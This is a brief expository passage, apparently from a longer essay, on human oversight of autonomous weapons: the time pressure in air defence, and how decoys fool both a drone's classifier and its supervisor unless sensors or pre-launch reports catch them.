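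Air defence is different, because holding fire on an unfamiliar object may let a missile through. Doubtful cases need a person most when holding fire is dangerous, and air defence crews are often close enough to the launcher to connect to it by a cable that jamming doesn't affect. They may still have too little time to decide.

Good decoys can fool a supervisor as well as the classifier because they look like ordinary targets to both. A drone that also carries a thermal sensor may detect on its own that a "tank" has no warm engine. A drone with only an ordinary camera needs outside information, such as a report that the enemy has set up dummies in a particular field. A person can radio that report to the drone or mark the field as off-limits before launch. The second method works even when the enemy jams the radio link, but only if the report arrives before the drone takes off.
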